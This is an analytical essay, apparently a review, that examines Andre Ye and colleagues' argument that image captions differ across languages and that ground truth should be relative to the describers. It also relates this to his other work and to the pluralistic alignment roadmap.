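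However, native captions are expensive to collect. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* describes a method that needs only a small number of them. A language model that can also process images rewrites existing captions to resemble how speakers of the target language describe things, using similar native captions as examples. The researchers added the rewritten captions to the data for fine-tuning a multilingual CLIP and tested the model on matching images with text in German and Japanese. Mean recall, which measures how often the right match is among the top results, rose by up to 3.5 points.

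This is more relevant to Ye's argument than the web-scale studies, because the method changes the descriptions without needing new photographs. Some of the gain might come from having more text for each image. The test also measures how well a model handles German and Japanese, so it supports Ye's advice about native captions more than his suggestion that multilingual captions would improve a model in English.

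## The case against a single ground truth

Ye's philosophical claim could be right even if multilingual captions never improved a model. In an appendix to the first version, headed "Relativizing Ground Truth", Ye and colleagues argue that no single set of labels is the objective truth about an image. Put in steps, and with the rest of the paper filling the gaps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A caption records what its writer found salient, because nobody lists everything in an image.
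2. What people find salient differs systematically between groups.
3. Developers train and score models on captions that come mostly from English speakers, and so treat one group's selection as correct.
4. Ground truth should therefore be relative to the people who describe the image.

In the second version, the team describe an image as a "nearly-infinite field of raw visual features" and say that any viewer attends to only some of them. They also warn there that the dominance of English could lead to a "perceptual monoculture". The phrase echoes "algorithmic monoculture", the subject of a 2021 paper they cite. In it, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of them would be alone.

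The equivalent for captions would be if image search, photo libraries and descriptions for blind people all left out the owl on the cat's pillow. Each omission is trivial, but nobody would come across the owl elsewhere and notice it was missing. Developers also train new models on captions that older models wrote, which could pass the omissions on.

The team raise this warning only as a possibility, and one of their results counts against the extreme version. LLaVA's French and Chinese captions include things that its English captions leave out, even though its training data was in English. The fine-tuning experiment gives the warning more support, since most of the fine-tuned models did best on captions from the same language as their fine-tuning data.

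### Seeing and mentioning

The first step is true of captions, but, as in the psychology experiments, people can differ in what they mention without differing in what they see. German usually requires a speaker to say whether a bottle on a table is standing or lying. An English speaker who writes that the bottle "is" on the table has presumably also seen which way up it is. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception* (2024), a study of image search across languages, similarly suggests that gendered nouns may lead German speakers to describe objects with distinctive attributes. Ye and colleagues accept the general point in the appendix to their first version, writing that grammar and convention "may incentivize the production of certain information over others".

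In the second version, they present their small experiment with English and Japanese speakers as a first test of whether the captions reflect differences in human perception. But a caption records what a person reports, which may leave out things they saw, and the team say that more work is needed on the psychological causes. A more direct test would be to show people the photograph of the cat and later ask them whether there was an owl on the pillow. If English speakers remembered the owl as often as Japanese speakers did, the difference would be in what people report.

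However, the argument about ground truth does not depend on a claim about perception. A model learns from what the captions contain, whatever the writers' reasons, so the argument still holds if "found salient" is replaced with "chose to mention". The reasons matter more when developers decide how to respond to differences between captions. If German speakers mention a detail because their grammar requires it, English readers may not miss it. But a model that leaves out the background serves Japanese speakers badly if they mention it because they care about it.

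### Groups and individuals

The second step depends on differences between groups, but the study groups people only by language. A French caption, for example, may come from Lyon or Dakar. In the first version of the paper, Ye and colleagues admit that they may overemphasise language, since combining captions from different models also increased coverage. Adding captions from a second source may help regardless of how that source differs from the first.

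Critics could also call this way of dividing people essentialist, meaning that it assumes members of a group share a fixed nature. The team raised this risk themselves. In the first version of their paper, they also worry that researchers will treat languages as material for improving AI instead of building systems that work for the people who speak them. That worry applies to some of their own advice, since they recommend exploring multilingual datasets as "repositories of perceptually diverse annotations".

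Ye and colleagues answer the charge of stereotyping by saying that their claims concern distributions, not every speaker. This works as a defence of the findings, but less well as a defence of products built on them. In the second version, they recommend that captioning and search tools consider users' "perceptual background", or even condition results on it. A tool that knows only that someone reads Japanese would have to give that person the average Japanese selection, which would stereotype them.

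They also recommend, more safely, that developers record annotators' country or culture and primary language, and at a minimum give each annotator a unique identifier so that researchers can tell which captions the same person wrote. Researchers could then compare the differences among Japanese speakers with the difference between the average Japanese speaker and the average English speaker. If the individual differences were much larger, a separate ground truth for each language would be almost as crude as a single one for everybody.

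### One scene, many true captions

The third step is easy to check with SPICE, the score used in the fine-tuning experiment. Suppose the reference caption is "a cat in a chair", which has three items: the cat, the chair and the relation between them. A model that writes exactly this scores 1. Another model writes "a cat in a chair next to an owl pillow", which adds the pillow, its owl pattern and its position. Only three of its six items are in the reference, so its score is only 0.67, although everything it wrote is true.

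Now suppose that the scorer merges the reference with a Japanese caption, so that it includes all six items. The fuller caption scores 1 and the shorter one 0.67. Scoring against one group's captions can penalise a model for a true statement, but adding more true items to the reference fixes the problem in this example without assuming that the truth varies from viewer to viewer.

The main weakness of the fourth step is that "ground truth" covers both whether there is an owl on the pillow and whether the owl deserves a place in a ten-word caption. Who is looking may well affect the (second) question, but not the first, and the first three steps support relativity only about what deserves a place. Ye and colleagues go further in the second version, where they write that their conclusions contest whether any perceived concept is "objective" at all, because even supposedly objective concepts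 are "first and foremost observed by human subjects". It is true that people have to observe the owl, but that does not make its presence relative to them.

The team's own method assumes a shared scene. They merge captions into one graph, which makes sense only if the captions describe the same things. In the appendix to the paper's first version, they call the image a "constant visual reference field". When they merged in captions one language at a time, each new language added something, though with diminishing returns. One would expect this if speakers of every language were drawing on the same set of visible things.

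Some descriptions are harder to combine. The captions of Ye's seascape give different numbers of rocks, and the count may depend on what counts as one rock. Languages may also divide a scene in different ways. In the appendix, Ye and colleagues cite the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure for the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words in the same language. Translation is always an approximation on this view. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody can compare the content of captions independently of language.

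Conflicts between ways of dividing up a scene would be a better basis for relativism than the missing owl, but the team's experiments could hardly have provided evidence of them. The team translated the captions and merged similar words before counting anything, which would have removed most such conflicts. The remaining differences were additions, which a single fuller description can include.

The comparison with Visual Genome raises a related problem, because its list of objects is the kind of fixed standard that Ye and colleagues dispute. They put "ground truth" in quotation marks when making the comparison and point out that the list leaves out visible things. For one street scene, it includes the buildings and the road but not the alleyway between them. They also complain that the list for a photograph of a desk does not distinguish the computer from the monitor, though the list they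 print for that image includes "screen".

They could also defend the comparison as an argument on their opponents' terms. Anyone who trusts Visual Genome has to accept that captions in English, French and Chinese cover more of it than three English captions do. Neither defence requires relativism. A list without the alleyway is incomplete. People may need a particular concept to think of the gap between two buildings as a thing, but once someone has pointed it out, anyone can check that it is there.

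### Ye's other work

Ye has listed phenomenology, philosophy of science and computer vision among his interests, and he has questioned the idea of a single correct label in several other projects. "Perspectival pluralism" would fairly describe what these projects share, though they make quite different claims about truth.

When annotators label medical images to train a model, they normally draw one boundary around a tumour or nodule, even where its edge is blurred. In *Confidence Contours*, Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023) had them draw two, one around the area they were confident about and another that also took in the area that might belong. In a test with 30 participants on lung scans and synthetic images, this method captured uncertainty without much extra effort. Ordinary segmentation models learned the double boundaries as well as single ones. Five medical experts found the resulting maps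 easier to interpret than maps that a model had produced by statistical estimation.

Here Ye objects to a label that hides the annotator's uncertainty. The nodule has an edge, and a better scan might show where it is. The English speakers who left out the owl were not uncertain about it, so their captions pose a different problem, though both cases need more than one label.

In early 2024 Ye began a project called "Visual Discursive Datasets", mentored by Ranjay Krishna. According to the Mary Gates Endowment for Students' *Andre Ye*, he contrasts "verdictive" datasets, which attach a definite label to each sample, with "discursive" ones. He argues that people form concepts such as morality, beauty and social norms through discussion, so a dataset should represent the discussion and not just a verdict. This approach suits questions such as whether a photograph is disrespectful, where people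 give reasons and sometimes change each other's minds. It suits the owl less well, because a discussion about whether it is there would end quickly, although whether it is worth mentioning is more open to argument.

Ye also wrote a philosophical essay, *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024), on machine ethics and feminist philosophy of science. It draws on Donna Haraway's "Situated Knowledges" (1988), which argues that every view, including one through an instrument, is partial and comes from a particular position. But Haraway also rejected relativism. She thought that people become more objective by being open about the position they see from and by connecting their partial views.

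For captions, this would mean recording who wrote each one and then combining the captions. This is close to what Ye and colleagues recommend for datasets, and it is easier to defend than the heading "Relativizing Ground Truth".

### Three kinds of pluralism

Ye was one of twelve authors of *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which argues that AI systems should be able to represent people with different values and perspectives. The paper objects that developers usually train language models to fit the average human preference, which treats variation between people as noise. Ye and colleagues make much the same complaint about metrics in computer vision.

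Sorensen and colleagues define three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The definitions are mainly for language models and the examples are not about captions, so applying them to the photograph of the cat is only an illustration.

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or as one answer that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. If W(x) is the set of reasonable answers to a question x, the model's output should be M(x) = W(x). For the cat, this would be a single description that includes the cat, its pose, the armchair and the owl.

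A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user specifies. It would mention the owl if a user asked for a caption like those Japanese speakers write, but might leave it out if the user asked for an English speaker's caption. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups can lead to stereotyping or "flattening", which is the danger in matching captions to a user's background.

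Under distributional pluralism, a model should give each answer as often as a chosen population does. Ye's team printed six people's captions of the cat picture, and only the three Japanese speakers mentioned the owl. If those six people were the population, the model should mention the owl half the time. This would be useful to a researcher simulating how people describe pictures, but odd in an app for blind users, who would hear about the owl or not depending on chance. Someone would also have to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues admit that it is unclear whose answers should count for a general-purpose model.

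Overton pluralism seems to suit captions best because different descriptions of an image, unlike conflicting values, can be combined without contradiction. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it or almost everyone would accept it, and reasonable if the evidence is inconclusive or a significant part of the population would accept it. "There is an owl on the pillow" is correct by this definition, and a description that includes both the cat and the owl says two true things. But if people disagree about whether it is wrong to keep a cat indoors, a model can report both views without being able to hold both, and an owner who asks what to do cannot follow both.

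They also define one model as a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the objectives are to include what English speakers would mention and what Japanese speakers would mention, adding the owl is a Pareto improvement. But with the indoor cat, an answer that satisfies one side more will usually satisfy the other less.

However, each extra object in a caption takes a blind person more time to hear, and a short caption has to leave something out. English and Japanese speakers might want different things left out, and a merged list wouldn't settle what to omit. But a designer can often avoid this conflict by providing a short caption and a way to ask for more.
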